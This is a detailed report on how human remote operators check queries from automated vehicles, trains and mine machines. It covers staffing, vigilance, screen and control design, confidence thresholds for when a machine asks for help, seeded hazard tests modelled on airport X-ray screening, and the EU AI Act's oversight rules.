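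A loader operator with three machines may be busier than a crossing operator with 17, because a loader needs remote control each time it fills its bucket. No comparable ratio is available for driverless trains that send queries, since the Dutch trials ran one vehicle at a time with people on board.

The Waymo ratio is not conclusive evidence that its cars rarely need help. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* infers that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, arguing that 70 people could not otherwise cover 3,000 vehicles. But if an answer took 20 seconds of an operator's time, 70 operators working without a pause could give 12,600 answers an hour. That is about four per vehicle per hour, or one for every two miles the fleet drives.

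The real rate must be lower, since operators have idle time and some of the 70 deal with collisions. The ratio alone doesn't show whether a car needs an answer every few miles or once a day, but it rules out continuous remote driving, which would take about one operator per moving car.

Waymo withholds the figures that would settle the question, although it told Markey that it tracks queries by city and time of day to plan staffing. At a March 2026 hearing on the blackout, its representatives declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors the ratio of operators to vehicles or when the company would increase its capacity, according to SFCTA. The February ratio is out of date because the fleet has since grown to more than 3,800 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*.

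A fixed legal ratio would be easy to enforce but would have the same flaw. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed the rule. One operator is more than enough for three vehicles that each send one query a day, but too few if an outage stops all three in the path of an ambulance. Limiting how long a stopped vehicle may wait for an answer would address the danger more directly, provided operators could not meet the limit by checking less.

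### Quiet shifts

Too little work can also make an operator less reliable. The Irish crossing desk handles up to 200 operations a day. If each took 30 seconds, from the picture appearing to the operator's answer, the work would total 100 minutes, or about 7 per cent of a 24-hour day. Traffic was lighter still on the afternoon of the error at Ashfield. A second operator at such a desk would barely reduce waiting, because there is hardly any queue, and would leave both people with less to do.

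People who watch for rare signals tend to detect fewer of them over time, often within the first half-hour, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It is most relevant to supervisors, who have to notice trouble without a prompt. An operator who waits for queries doesn't have to keep watching between them, because each query comes with an alarm or a new picture. The alarm prompts the operator to look at the screen, but they may still not take in what it shows.

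Shift patterns differ considerably among the companies that described them to Markey.

| Company | Usual shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days a week | Lunch and further breaks, away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, including lunch | 10 minutes after every 75 minutes worked, plus a 30-minute lunch |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch |
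| Waymo | About 9 hours | Operators log out when they need to |

May Mobility limits each stretch of work to 75 minutes. Tesla's three breaks divide the active time into four stretches averaging almost two hours. The companies' letters gave no error rates by hour of shift, so readers can't tell from them whether shorter stretches produce better answers. May Mobility's schedule fits the evidence on vigilance best. Aurora's night shifts add the risk of fatigue to the risk of boredom.

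Waymo's arrangement depends on operators recognising that they are tired, and on having enough colleagues. When someone logs out, the system passes their work to others in the pool. A lone mine controller, like some of those Chirgwin observed, has nobody to take over. In the invented mine, ten queries would build up during a ten-minute break. The controller can answer 80 queries an hour and receives 60, so clearing the backlog would take 30 minutes after the break.

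The companies also try to limit distractions during quiet periods. Aurora restricts irrelevant conversation and personal devices, May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks general web browsing, and Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor. These rules are sensible because students in the chemical plant experiments checked far less when they had a competing task, but they do nothing about mind wandering. Tesla says its software detects inattentiveness, but does not explain how it does this or how often it is right.

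A second task could in principle keep an operator alert during long gaps between queries, as long as it stopped when one arrived. The chemical plant experiments don't settle this, because their second task competed with the checks instead of filling the time between them.

### Practice when queries become rare

As software improves, operators get less practice at answering queries, and the queries that remain may be harder. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. These shares don't show how the total changed, but if other kinds of query had stayed equally common, it would have fallen by almost nine-tenths. An operator who had learned the job on stationary obstacles would now spend most of their time on other kinds of query.

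Reducing the number of queries can make hazards much rarer for an operator. Suppose one query in 2,000 hides a real hazard and an operator answers 60 an hour over an eight-hour shift. The operator will meet a hazard about once every four shifts. At six queries an hour, this becomes once every 42 shifts, or about every two months for someone working five days a week. But if the software mainly stops asking about harmless scenes, hazards will be as frequent as before and make up a larger share of the queries, which should make them easier to catch.

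Companies can replace some of the lost practice with simulation. Waymo trains operators with playback of recorded events and makes them requalify every six months. May Mobility turns interactions that an operator could have handled better into simulations. Both methods can expose operators to scenes they rarely see at work, though operators know the training is a test.

An organisation could also give each operator more machines as queries become rarer, which would keep operators as busy and as well practised as before. Waymo told Markey that it expects its query rate per mile to keep falling and its staffing levels to change accordingly. If staffing follows average demand, there will be fewer operators per vehicle to respond when a blackout causes hundreds of cars to send queries at once.

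## Which screens and controls make the operator look?

Staffing limits the time an operator has for each query, but the screen and controls influence whether the operator spends that time looking. The designer has to decide when the machine asks, how it words the question, what it shows, how the operator answers and what happens if nobody answers. Most safeguards take extra time or cause false holds.

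### When the machine asks

Software that interprets a scene often gives each possible answer a score, such as 0.92 for "clear" and 0.05 for "person". The simplest rule uses a fixed threshold, such as 0.9. The machine continues if "clear" scores above it and otherwise sends the operator a query. A higher threshold lets fewer hazards through without a query, but it also adds queries about harmless scenes, so operators are busier and a smaller share of the scenes they check are dangerous.

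The scores themselves may be misleading, because an answer with a score of 0.9 may be right much less than 90 per cent of the time. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from the software's record on past cases instead of taking its scores at face value. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), researchers use the method on a model that checks a robot's possible actions, with an "error budget" that the user chooses in advance. Applied to a stopped train, it could work like this:

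1. Collect past scenes for which someone has established the right answer. For each one, subtract the software's score for the right answer from 1. A high result means that the software did badly.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate, α, and sort the n results from smallest to largest.
3. Take the result in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. In a new scene, keep every answer for which 1 minus the score is no higher than the cut-off.
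5. If exactly one answer remains, act on it. Otherwise, send a query.

With 19 past scenes and an error rate of 10 per cent, the cut-off is the 18th result (20 × 0.9 = 18). If that result is 0.70, the software keeps every answer with a score of at least 0.30.

| Score for "clear" | Score for "person" | Score for "debris" | Answers kept | What the train does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Clear | Continues |
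| 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.07 | Clear, person | Sends a query |
| 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.03 | Person | Stays stopped |

If the new scene is of the same kind as the 19 old ones, its result is equally likely to fall in any of 20 positions among them. It has a 90 per cent chance of falling in the first 18, so the right answer is among those kept at least 90 per cent of the time.

That promise is an average over all scenes, so it is weak when hazards are rare. If one scene in 2,000 hides a hazard, the software could discard the right answer in every hazardous scene and still stay within its 10 per cent error limit. The remedy is to set the threshold from hazardous scenes alone. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot that might spill a bottle. The researchers took past runs that ended in a spill, found the movements that caused it, and used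 them to set the point at which a backup controller takes over.

A railway could use the same approach to limit the share of real hazards that pass without a query, but the lowest limit it could guarantee with n recorded hazards is 1 ÷ (n + 1). It would need at least 99 recorded hazards to guarantee a limit of 1 per cent, and with 12 it could guarantee no better than about 8 per cent.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that past and new cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. A threshold based on summer scenes may fail in snow. The software might give "clear" a score of 0.97 when a snowdrift half hides a person, and the train would continue without asking anyone. A change in conditions can also produce too many queries, as the San Francisco blackout did for Waymo. Thousands of video frames from one journey are a poor substitute for varied cases,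 because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene.

Errors can also build up over a task. A robot that is right 99 per cent of the time at each of ten independent steps gets all ten right only about 90 per cent of the time. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore bases the threshold for requesting an expert's help on whether the robot succeeds at the whole task. It also summarises earlier attempts to reduce unnecessary queries, which either improved the robot's reasoning before setting the threshold or retrained the model to leave fewer possible answers.

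None of this accounts for the operator's mistakes. Suppose the software lets 1 per cent of hazards through without a query and operators miss 10 per cent of the rest. Of 1,000 hazards, 10 get past the software and 99 get past the operators, for a total of 109. A stricter threshold that let only one hazard through without a query would cut the total to about 101. But if the extra harmless queries raised the operators' miss rate from 10 to 11 per cent, the total would be about 111, slightly worse than before.

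### How the question is worded

An operator can answer a yes-or-no question quickly, but also without looking at the picture. The operator has to use the picture to answer an open question such as "what do you see, and where?"

| Question | Answer that releases the machine | What an operator who has not looked can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it safe to pass?" | "Yes" | Press "yes" |
| "Is this a school bus with active signals?" | "No" | Press "no" |
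| "What do you see, and where?" | A description of a harmless scene | Guess, and perhaps contradict the sensors |

The software can check an open answer against its sensor data. If the operator reports a plastic bag on the left of the track but the radar has found a large object on the right, the machine can stay in its safe hold and ask again. An open answer also distinguishes mistakes that would produce the same "No", such as, in the Austin case, misreading the type of bus and misreading its lights.

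The near miss at Dock Lane, where the signaller may have answered automatically, gives some support for making the operator describe the scene, but this is evidence from one telephone call, not from a comparison of two wordings.

An open question works less well at a level crossing, where the true answer is almost always "nothing" and an operator can say that as automatically as "clear". Asking how many cars are waiting outside the barriers would make the operator look at the picture, but would draw attention to the wrong part of it. An open question suits a machine that has stopped for a particular object, because the operator usually has something to name.

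Fuller answers also take longer. At the invented mine with 30 trucks and one controller, adding 10 seconds to a 45-second check would raise the controller's utilisation from 75 to 92 per cent and the mean wait from 135 seconds to about ten minutes. A mine that wanted fuller answers would probably have to hire another controller first.

A compromise is to offer a short list of descriptions, including "cannot tell". Conformal prediction could supply the list, since it keeps the answers the software cannot rule out. The software should show them in no particular order and without scores, so that the operator does not just pick the one it rates highest. The list must also include "none of these", because the right answer will sometimes be missing.

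### Whether to show the machine's guess

Showing the machine's guess can help an operator find something small or unfamiliar, but it also encourages automation bias, which affected even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The guess is also least reliable when the operator needs help, because the machine sends queries when its confidence is low.

Alternatively, the system can hide its guess until the operator has answered, then compare the two answers and prompt the operator to look again if they differ. This keeps the operator's judgement separate, but it slows the first answer and adds a second check after each disagreement. It does not help when the operator and the system make the same mistake.

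Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, tested how a machine's assessment affects people who supervise automated cars. They asked 24 people to monitor simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine cars for 15 minutes each. Each car appeared as a video with a text message giving the reason for any stop, a timer showing how long it had stood still, and a coloured border. Participants had to identify stuck cars and pass them to an imaginary colleague.

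After a car had stood still for 10 seconds, its border usually turned amber. In each session, the researchers left this alert out of the last event for one car. They designed half of these events to prompt an intervention, and the rest were long but harmless stops.

Without the alert, people intervened more often in both kinds of stop, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more stuck cars. The alert therefore reduced unnecessary interventions, but also some that may have been needed. In signal detection terms, it seems to have changed people's willingness to intervene more than their ability to tell the two kinds of stop apart. The paper gives the rates only in a chart.

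The researchers suggest that an unexplained stop creates tension and that people prefer doing something to waiting. An amber border reassured participants that the car was aware of its situation. But participants may have intervened simply because the car seemed faulty. They had learned that green meant the car was moving and amber meant a stop that was probably temporary, so intervening was a reasonable response to a car that stood still for much longer than 10 seconds without turning amber.

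The text message had the strongest effect. When a car sent a request for help, participants helped 92 per cent of the time, and when it did not, they left it alone 94 per cent of the time. Most said they used the messages to decide. This is efficient if the messages are right, but a car that wrongly reports an ordinary traffic queue may get no help.

Cars picking up or dropping off passengers accounted for 53.7 per cent of the unnecessary interventions. The participants could not see the passengers' progress, and some asked for a camera inside the car or further messages. Unlike a coloured border, these would give them evidence to judge for themselves.

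Bogg and Birrell recommend a confirming message when the car is performing as expected and no message when it is unsure. Silence is a risky signal for a confirmation desk, because a broken link also produces silence. A message such as "I cannot tell why I have stopped" would be clearer.

### Pointing to the problem

A system can also show the operator where to look without suggesting an answer. Schackmann, Dreßler and colleagues tested this at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, in an online experiment with 160 participants, 28 of them working train drivers (*Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation*, 2025).

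Each participant received eight take-over requests, which are alerts telling the operator that the train needs attention. After each request, they watched a ten-second video of a remote operator's screen. The reason for the request could be in the camera view, the display of the train's condition or the notification window, and participants had to find and understand it within the first five seconds. The screen then went blank and they had to report the reason.

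When a request came, some participants heard only a warning tone, while others got a guide that directed them first to the most critical part of the screen. Between requests, participants monitored the train in one block of four requests and worked on a demanding visual search task in the other.

On average, participants found 5.3 of the eight reasons, or about 66 per cent. The guide multiplied the odds of finding a reason by 2.18, and the search task multiplied them by 0.66. Schackmann and colleagues do not give the detection rates for each condition. If the groups were equal in size and everyone were equally able, those odds ratios would correspond to roughly these rates:

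| Comparison | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tone or guide | 58% with the tone | 75% with the guide |
| Search task or monitoring | 62% with the search task | 71% with monitoring |

The real gaps are probably a little smaller, because the statistical model allowed for differences in people's ability. *Remote Operation in Teleoperated Railways* (Schackmann, 2025), the thesis behind the paper, reports that the guide helped with or without the search task.

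The researchers also measured situation awareness, meaning how well people grasped the whole scene. Once in each block, after the screen went blank, they asked participants about 16 items of information. Participants answered 52.3 per cent correctly. The guide did not reduce this score, so pointing to one part of the screen did not appear to make people ignore the rest.

Unexpectedly, the search task raised the score by about 5.5 percentage points. It may have kept people alert, while switching back to the train used up the first few seconds, when they needed to find the reason. A second task during quiet periods is therefore a doubtful remedy for boredom, because it improved people's general knowledge of the scene but made them more likely to miss what mattered. It also raised their reported workload from 119 to 134 on a scale where 100 is ideal.

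Train drivers were not clearly better than other people at finding the reasons. They scored somewhat higher on the 16 items, especially without the search task, but the difference could have been due to chance. The experiment included only 28 drivers, all new to the screen, so it cannot rule out a benefit from experience.

The result is encouraging for attention guides, with two reservations. First, every request had a real cause, so participants did not see a long run of harmless scenes that could have made them careless. Second, the guide pointed to the right place. A train's software may be able to locate an object it can't identify, but it could also highlight a harmless bag while a person stands outside the highlighted area. The experiment does not show how often operators would then miss the person.

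The study also shows the value of an open question. Participants failed to name the reason about a third of the time. If the researchers had asked only whether the train could continue, some of those people might have guessed correctly, and the researchers would have missed the failure.

### What the picture has to show

Video can reveal people whom an operator would miss in a still image, as it did at Ashfield, but only if the operator is watching before those people stop moving.

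A short replay could help an operator who turned to the monitor late. At Ashfield, about 25 seconds passed between the train triggering the barriers and the barriers closing. Replaying that period at four times normal speed would take about six seconds, or 20 minutes over a day with 200 operations. The screen would have to return to the live picture before the operator could answer, because a person can enter during the replay. Someone who kept still throughout would remain hard to see.

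It is easier to specify the area a camera must show than how clearly the operator must be able to see what is in it. The Irish design standard that the RAIU describes requires the picture to extend at least to the outer edges of the four barrier machines and barrier booms, and to 2 metres above the ground. The picture at Ashfield covered the required area, but the operator still missed two people.

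The standard also gives an example of a well-positioned camera, which faces north, roughly at right angles to the road traffic. The cameras at Ashfield face south-east, roughly towards the sun around noon in an Irish summer. They would therefore tend to show the shaded side of anyone on the crossing, which may have contributed to the poor contrast.

A national review in 2019 also found that on Dublin's electrified suburban lines, the overhead wires and their supports could block the view of cameras mounted above them. The railway planned to investigate lower cameras and to fit LED floodlights at all camera crossings for a better picture at night. The RAIU also asked the railway to make people beside the barrier machines more visible, although the machines already have stripes for contrast.

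Resolution limits what even a careful operator can see. In *HTO Analysis on Remote Shunting Operations*, Dreßler, Brandenburger and colleagues (2025) tested a remote workstation with 24 Swiss train drivers, who controlled a locomotive in a Zurich yard by day and by night. The drivers could do most of the tasks effectively, except for detecting a brake shoe (a small wedge that stops a vehicle from rolling) on the track and working out exactly where in the yard the locomotive was.

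Dreßler and colleagues recommend a larger visible area and objects that are easier to recognise. With the same camera, a wider view makes objects harder to recognise because each one covers fewer pixels. For example, a camera with a picture 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree view has about 17 pixels per metre at a distance of 100 metres, so an object 10 centimetres wide covers fewer than two. More cameras or a sharper one would help but would need more data capacity, and the researchers leave open how best to balance the two aims.

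Video delay matters less for a confirmation than for remote driving, as long as the machine is standing still. In *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling*, Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026) measured a delay of 150 to 200 milliseconds from camera to screen when drivers in Utrecht controlled a train about 120 kilometres away. At the line's top speed of 125 km/h, a train travels about 7 metres in 200 milliseconds. When the train is stopped, only its surroundings can change during the delay. For example, a person beside it may have taken a step.

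In the Dutch drivers' 92 runs, the safety driver on board had to step in once for a safety reason, which involved recognising a lineside signal. On their first day, drivers also had trouble telling signals apart and judging speed and distance. Braakman and colleagues think the screens, the video and the short training all contributed.

When a music festival with 17,500 visitors took place beside the test site, the network connection became too poor to drive the train remotely. Operators need to know when the connection is failing, because a frozen picture of an empty track looks safe. A clock on the video and a warning when new images stop arriving would help them notice. Dreßler and colleagues recommend continuing to inform operators about the connection quality.

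### Buttons, delays and marks

Operators at Irish crossings must press two "Crossing Clear" buttons within ten seconds of each other. This protects against an accidental touch, but there is no minimum interval, so an operator can press both almost at once. At Ashfield, pressing both buttons and requesting the signals took about a second and had probably become a single routine.

The RAIU proposed that the railway consider locking the second button for a period after the first press, to give the operator time to check. The timing at Ashfield suggests this might have helped. The woman lifted the child over the barrier seven seconds after the operator pressed the buttons. With a ten-second delay, the monitor would have shown this while the signals were still at red, but a five-second delay would have ended just before it.

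The public record does not show that the railway adopted the proposal. In August 2026, more than five years after the investigation, RAIU's *Recommendation* page still listed it as "Open / In progress" and gave no reason for the delay. The key in RAIU's *Recommendations* defines this status as meaning that evidence from the railway is pending or the work is incomplete.

If the delay lasted ten seconds or more, the railway would have to extend the existing time limit for the second press. Ten seconds per operation would also add 27 to 33 minutes a day at a desk with 160 to 200 operations. The barriers would have to close earlier, or the signals would clear later and some trains might have to brake.

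An operator can also spend the delay looking at something else, and answering more slowly did not help in the laboratory experiments on rare targets. A delay is most likely to help when a person on the crossing is about to move, as at Ashfield.

With forced marking, the operator would have to touch each area of the picture, such as the space beside each barrier machine, after checking it and before the approval button unlocked. This would prevent the operator from forgetting a known hiding place and leave a record of what they had marked. Four marks of one second each would take about 13 minutes over 200 operations.

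The objection is that people turn extra clicks into habit. An operator could learn the four positions just as they learned the two buttons. Loader operators at Northparkes formed such a habit with fault messages. At Helpston, a signaller overrode the crossing's protection within seconds, even though this required pressing two controls together.

Changing the order of the areas each time would make the movement harder to learn, but a mark would still show only that the operator had touched the screen. Asking for marks only on difficult pictures would save time and keep marking unusual, but the system would have to recognise which pictures are difficult.

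Operators can also forget an extra step. The RAIU warned that an operator of this type of crossing might confirm that it is clear but forget to request the signals, which could lead to a train passing a red signal.

### A second reader

When two operators must both approve, one can catch the other's lapse. If each missed 10 per cent of hazards independently, both would miss 1 per cent. The benefit is much smaller if they struggle with the same pictures.

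Suppose that of 100 hazards, 90 are easy to see and 10 are obscured. Each operator misses 2 per cent of the easy ones and 82 per cent of the obscured ones, or 10 hazards in total. If two operators looked separately at the same pictures, both would miss about seven of the same hazards, nearly all of them obscured. Giving the second operator a different view, or asking someone at the site, would catch more of those seven than another look at the same screen.

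The second reader also has to answer without seeing the first reader's decision. Otherwise each may rely on the other, as the operator's colleague did at Ashfield.

With double reading, two controllers in the invented mine would both have to check every truck. Each would be as busy as one working alone, and the truck would have to wait for the slower of them. If either could refuse, and each wrongly held 1 per cent of harmless queries, false holds would almost double.

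To limit the extra work, a query can go to a second reader only when the first answers "cannot tell", the picture is poor, or the answer conflicts with the sensors. If that applied to 5 per cent of queries, checking work would rise by only about 5 per cent. But this would not catch an operator who confidently approved a clear-looking picture without checking it.

### Taking an approval back

Some operators notice a hazard just after they approve. "Emergency Alert" at the Irish crossings is designed for this. It turns the signals back to red and also brings the picture back to the monitor.

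A cancel control works only if the machine can still stop in time. At Ashfield there were more than four minutes to spare, but at Ahane the train was already too close to stop at the signal. A robotaxi that moves as soon as it gets an answer leaves no time to cancel, so its designers would have to add a pause of a second or two before it sets off and accept that delay on every query.

The operator also needs to be able to see anything that should change their mind. The Irish monitors normally go blank once the signals have cleared, although the operator can keep the picture by switching the "Initiation" button on the touchscreen from "Auto" to "Local". Keeping it on until the train arrived would give the operator another chance to see someone move. On a busy desk, though, pictures of crossings already dealt with could distract the operator from those that still need an answer.

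Operators should have one obvious way to cancel. At Ashfield and Ahane, the operators used the separate signal controls instead of "Emergency Alert". In July 2026, the RAIU still listed its recommendation about those controls as open.

### When no answer comes

An operator may be busy, away from the desk or cut off by a network failure. The designer can choose among several responses, or use them in sequence.

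| Response to silence | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the safe hold | Moving without a check | Blocks the road or track |
| Pass the query to another operator | One person being absent or overloaded | Takes a colleague's time, and the colleague may not know what happened earlier |
| Move to a safer stopping place | Standing in traffic | The software has to manage the manoeuvre alone |
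| Continue if the software becomes confident | Long queues of stopped machines | Removes the operator's check |

The last option is reasonable when the scene has changed, for example because a pedestrian has walked away. It is much riskier when only time has passed. Software that lowers its threshold the longer it waits would release the most machines during an outage, when operators are least able to catch its mistakes.

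Showing the operator how long a machine has waited could also lead to false releases. In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, participants became much more likely to intervene the longer the car was stopped, whether or not it needed help. They could only call a colleague, which was a cautious step. At a confirmation desk, the quickest way to end a wait is to approve, so the same impatience could make operators release machines wrongly. The timer could instead be shown to a supervisor, who can bring in another operator.

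The machine should also limit how old a picture can be when the operator answers. If the link freezes and the operator approves a picture that is 30 seconds old, the machine should discard the answer and send a new picture with a new query.

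## How is an operator's checking tested and regulated?

Even with a good screen, an organisation needs to measure how many hazards its operators miss. The records a control room already keeps, such as approvals and answer times, are a poor guide to this. A seeded test, which places a known hazard among ordinary queries, gives a much better estimate. Airports have used such tests for more than 20 years.

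### What ordinary records can show

If one query in 2,000 hides a hazard, a perfect operator approves 99.95 per cent of queries and one who rubber-stamps approves 100 per cent. At 200 queries a shift, the perfect operator refuses one query every ten shifts on average. In about one in seven 20-shift periods, that operator would have nothing to refuse.

Operators may approve quickly because they are skilled or because they are careless, so answer times are an ambiguous measure of checking. They do reveal extreme cases, such as an answer given before the picture has loaded.

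Reviewing recordings can show whether an answer was right, but it takes a lot of work. An operator who misses a fifth of hazards at a prevalence of 1 in 2,000 makes one false release in 10,000 queries, so a reviewer would have to watch about 50 shifts of recordings to expect to find one. The reviewer might also miss it, because false releases are even rarer than the hazards the operator was looking for. Reviewing only suspicious cases, such as those where a machine braked soon after its release, finds more errors per hour, but it cannot give a miss rate because nobody knows how many errors remain in the other recordings.

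High agreement between two operators does not show that either is checking carefully, because two people who each refused 1 per cent of queries at random would still agree on 98 per cent of them. A more useful measure is the share of hazards caught by one operator that the other misses. If their errors were independent, this would equal the second operator's miss rate, even if the total number of hazards were unknown.

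The calculation underestimates the miss rate when operators tend to miss the same hazards. In the earlier example of a second reader, each operator missed 10 hazards in 100, but about seven of those were the same. The second operator therefore missed only about three of the 90 hazards that the first caught, which gives a miss rate below 4 per cent instead of the true 10.

Eye tracking records where a person looks. It could show that an operator approved a crossing without looking at the space beside a barrier machine, or that the signaller at Helpston never looked left. It cannot show whether someone recognised what they looked at, and an operator may look directly at a person standing in shadow and not notice them. Eye tracking is therefore better at detecting rubber-stamping than at measuring misses.

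### Why ordinary operation is too slow a test

The number of hazards needed to measure a miss rate is approximately:

1.96² × m × (1 − m) ÷ E²

Here m is the expected miss rate, E is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95 per cent confidence. For a miss rate near 20 per cent and a margin of 10 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.01, or about 62 hazards. If 1 query in 2,000 involves a hazard, an operator would have to answer 124,000 queries to see that many, which would take 620 shifts at 200 queries a shift. At 220 shifts a year, that is almost three years, and the operator's skill and the equipment could both change in that time.

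If one query in 100 is a seeded hazard, 6,200 confirmations are enough, or 31 shifts. The table extends the calculation to stricter tests.

| Aim of the test | Hazards needed | Shifts without seeding | Shifts with 1 in 100 seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a miss rate near 20% to within 10 points | 62 | 620 | 31 |
| Measure a miss rate near 20% to within 5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 123 |
| Show that the miss rate is below 5%, with no misses | 59 | 590 | 30 |
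| Show that the miss rate is below 1%, with no misses | 299 | 2,990 | 150 |

The last two rows use a different calculation because the formula is unreliable for very low miss rates. An operator who misses 5 per cent of hazards has just under a 5 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching 59 in a row. If the operator missed even one, the test would have to be longer.

Seeding also makes an operator's misses easier to detect, because the organisation already knows about every hazard it has planted. In ordinary operation, somebody has to discover the hazards that the operator let through.

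A control centre can get a result sooner by pooling its operators' responses. Twenty operators who each receive two seeds a shift would together receive more than 62 by the end of their second shift. But the result would measure the group, and a good average can hide one operator who misses half the hazards.

### False weapons in airport X-rays

Planting test signals is an older idea than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. By 2000, manufacturers were building test signals into airport X-ray machines in the United States. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the system would record each screener's responses and that staff would download them every three months.

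The method, called threat image projection, works as follows:

1. The software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1 and 4 per cent of passengers' bags.
2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether it had added one.
3. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the false item. If it had not, staff search the bag.
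4. The system records whether the screener caught or missed each false item.

In the largest test of the method, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a false item to 2.9 per cent of bags, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them.

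The researchers first asked how many events it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. They used reliability as the criterion, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. When a score has consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining, the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9.

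| Reliability | Events per screener, first half-year | Events per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The numbers roughly doubled because detection improved. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the differences between them shrank and became harder to measure. Screeners may have become more skilled, but they may also have learned to recognize the images, since the airport guaranteed to replace only a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90 per cent.

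They then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners caught 79 per cent. A screener whose score on the false images was one standard deviation above average had almost 50 per cent higher odds of catching the item. Screeners scored higher on the false images than in the covert tests, though, so one who catches 90 per cent of false weapons will probably catch a smaller percentage of real ones.

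This is good evidence that seeded tests measure something real, but it comes from a single airport. An earlier study, summarised by Buser and colleagues, found that seeded test results correlated moderately with covert test results in one data set but not in another. Screeners judged about a third of the images at one airport unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that artificial-looking images could undermine the method, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*.

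Besides scoring individuals, the data can show how long people can work before their detection declines. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes an airport study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The robotaxi companies could use seeded tests in the same way to find out whether their operators need a break after 75 minutes or after two hours.

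### How far the method carries over

Seeding, or mixing test queries in with real ones, suits robotaxis best, because operators who answer for a whole pool of vehicles would have little reason to suspect that a recorded query wasn't live. Waymo already plays back recorded events in training, so it presumably has much of the material.

Inserting false images is harder at level crossings than in baggage screening, because an X-ray of a bag is a still image, while a false pedestrian on live video would have to move, cast a shadow and match the weather. Replaying a recorded scene avoids this problem, though the operator could notice that the traffic or the time of day was wrong. A railway could also copy the airports' covert tests by putting a dummy on a crossing while the line is closed to trains.

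Showing mine controllers a planted image would test only part of their check, because they also rely on radio reports about roads they cannot see. A realistic test would need a colleague to radio in an incomplete report and record whether the controller asked for the missing information.

Testers should not plant a wrong suture plan during a real operation. Surgeons could take the test in a simulator or on recorded operations, but they would know it was a test. Because they would expect errors, they would probably detect more of them than during a long real operation.

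In every sector, the choice of planted hazards matters as much as their number. An organisation that plants obvious hazards, such as a car parked across the rails in sunshine, will overestimate how well its operators check. The hazards should resemble scenes in which the software fails or people are hard to see, such as someone standing still beside a barrier machine.

### Does seeding change what it measures?

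If one query in 2,000 hides a real hazard, adding a test hazard to one in 100 makes hazards about 21 times as common. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so the test may overstate how well operators would do without it.

The objection is much stronger against a short audit than against permanent seeding. If a railway seeds its queries for six weeks and then stops, the score comes from conditions the operators no longer work under. With permanent seeding, they always work at the higher prevalence. Airports use false images partly to keep threats from becoming so rare that screeners stop expecting them.

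Permanent seeding has this benefit only if operators cannot tell the seeds from real hazards. An operator who learns to recognise the false pedestrians may watch for those and miss a real one. Feedback can also mislead. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it added nothing. The equivalent mistake on a railway would be to take a real person on the crossing for a test and carry on. Operators therefore have to respond to a seed exactly as they would to a real hazard, including by using any emergency button.

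Seeded hazards measure how often an operator approves something dangerous, but not how often they refuse something safe, so an operator could score perfectly by refusing everything. Reviewers can measure wrongful refusals by checking the ordinary queries an operator refused, since nearly all ordinary queries are harmless. This is harder at airports because screeners also reject bags for breaches such as oversized liquids.

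### Keeping the test away from the machine

If an operator misses the error in a seeded test query and approves it, the approval must not move anything. The safest design does not connect the seeded query to any machine and sends the answer only to a scoring database. If a real machine is waiting, it should stay in its safe hold until the operator has answered a separate query that shows a live picture.

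Adding a false hazard, such as a person, to a live scene is riskier. An operator who approves the altered picture has not properly checked the real scene, and an operator who spots the false person may not look for a real one. The system should discard either answer and ask again, as airports do when a screener catches a false item.

A recorded test scene also blocks the operator's view of the live crossing, so it should end as soon as a train triggers the real sequence. But tests that run only between trains measure how well operators check when they are not busy and checking is easier.

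### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

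Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act unevenly divides responsibility for the problem between the provider and the organisation that uses the system. The provider can put a warning on the screen, but the organisation decides how many machines each operator is responsible for and how long shifts last.

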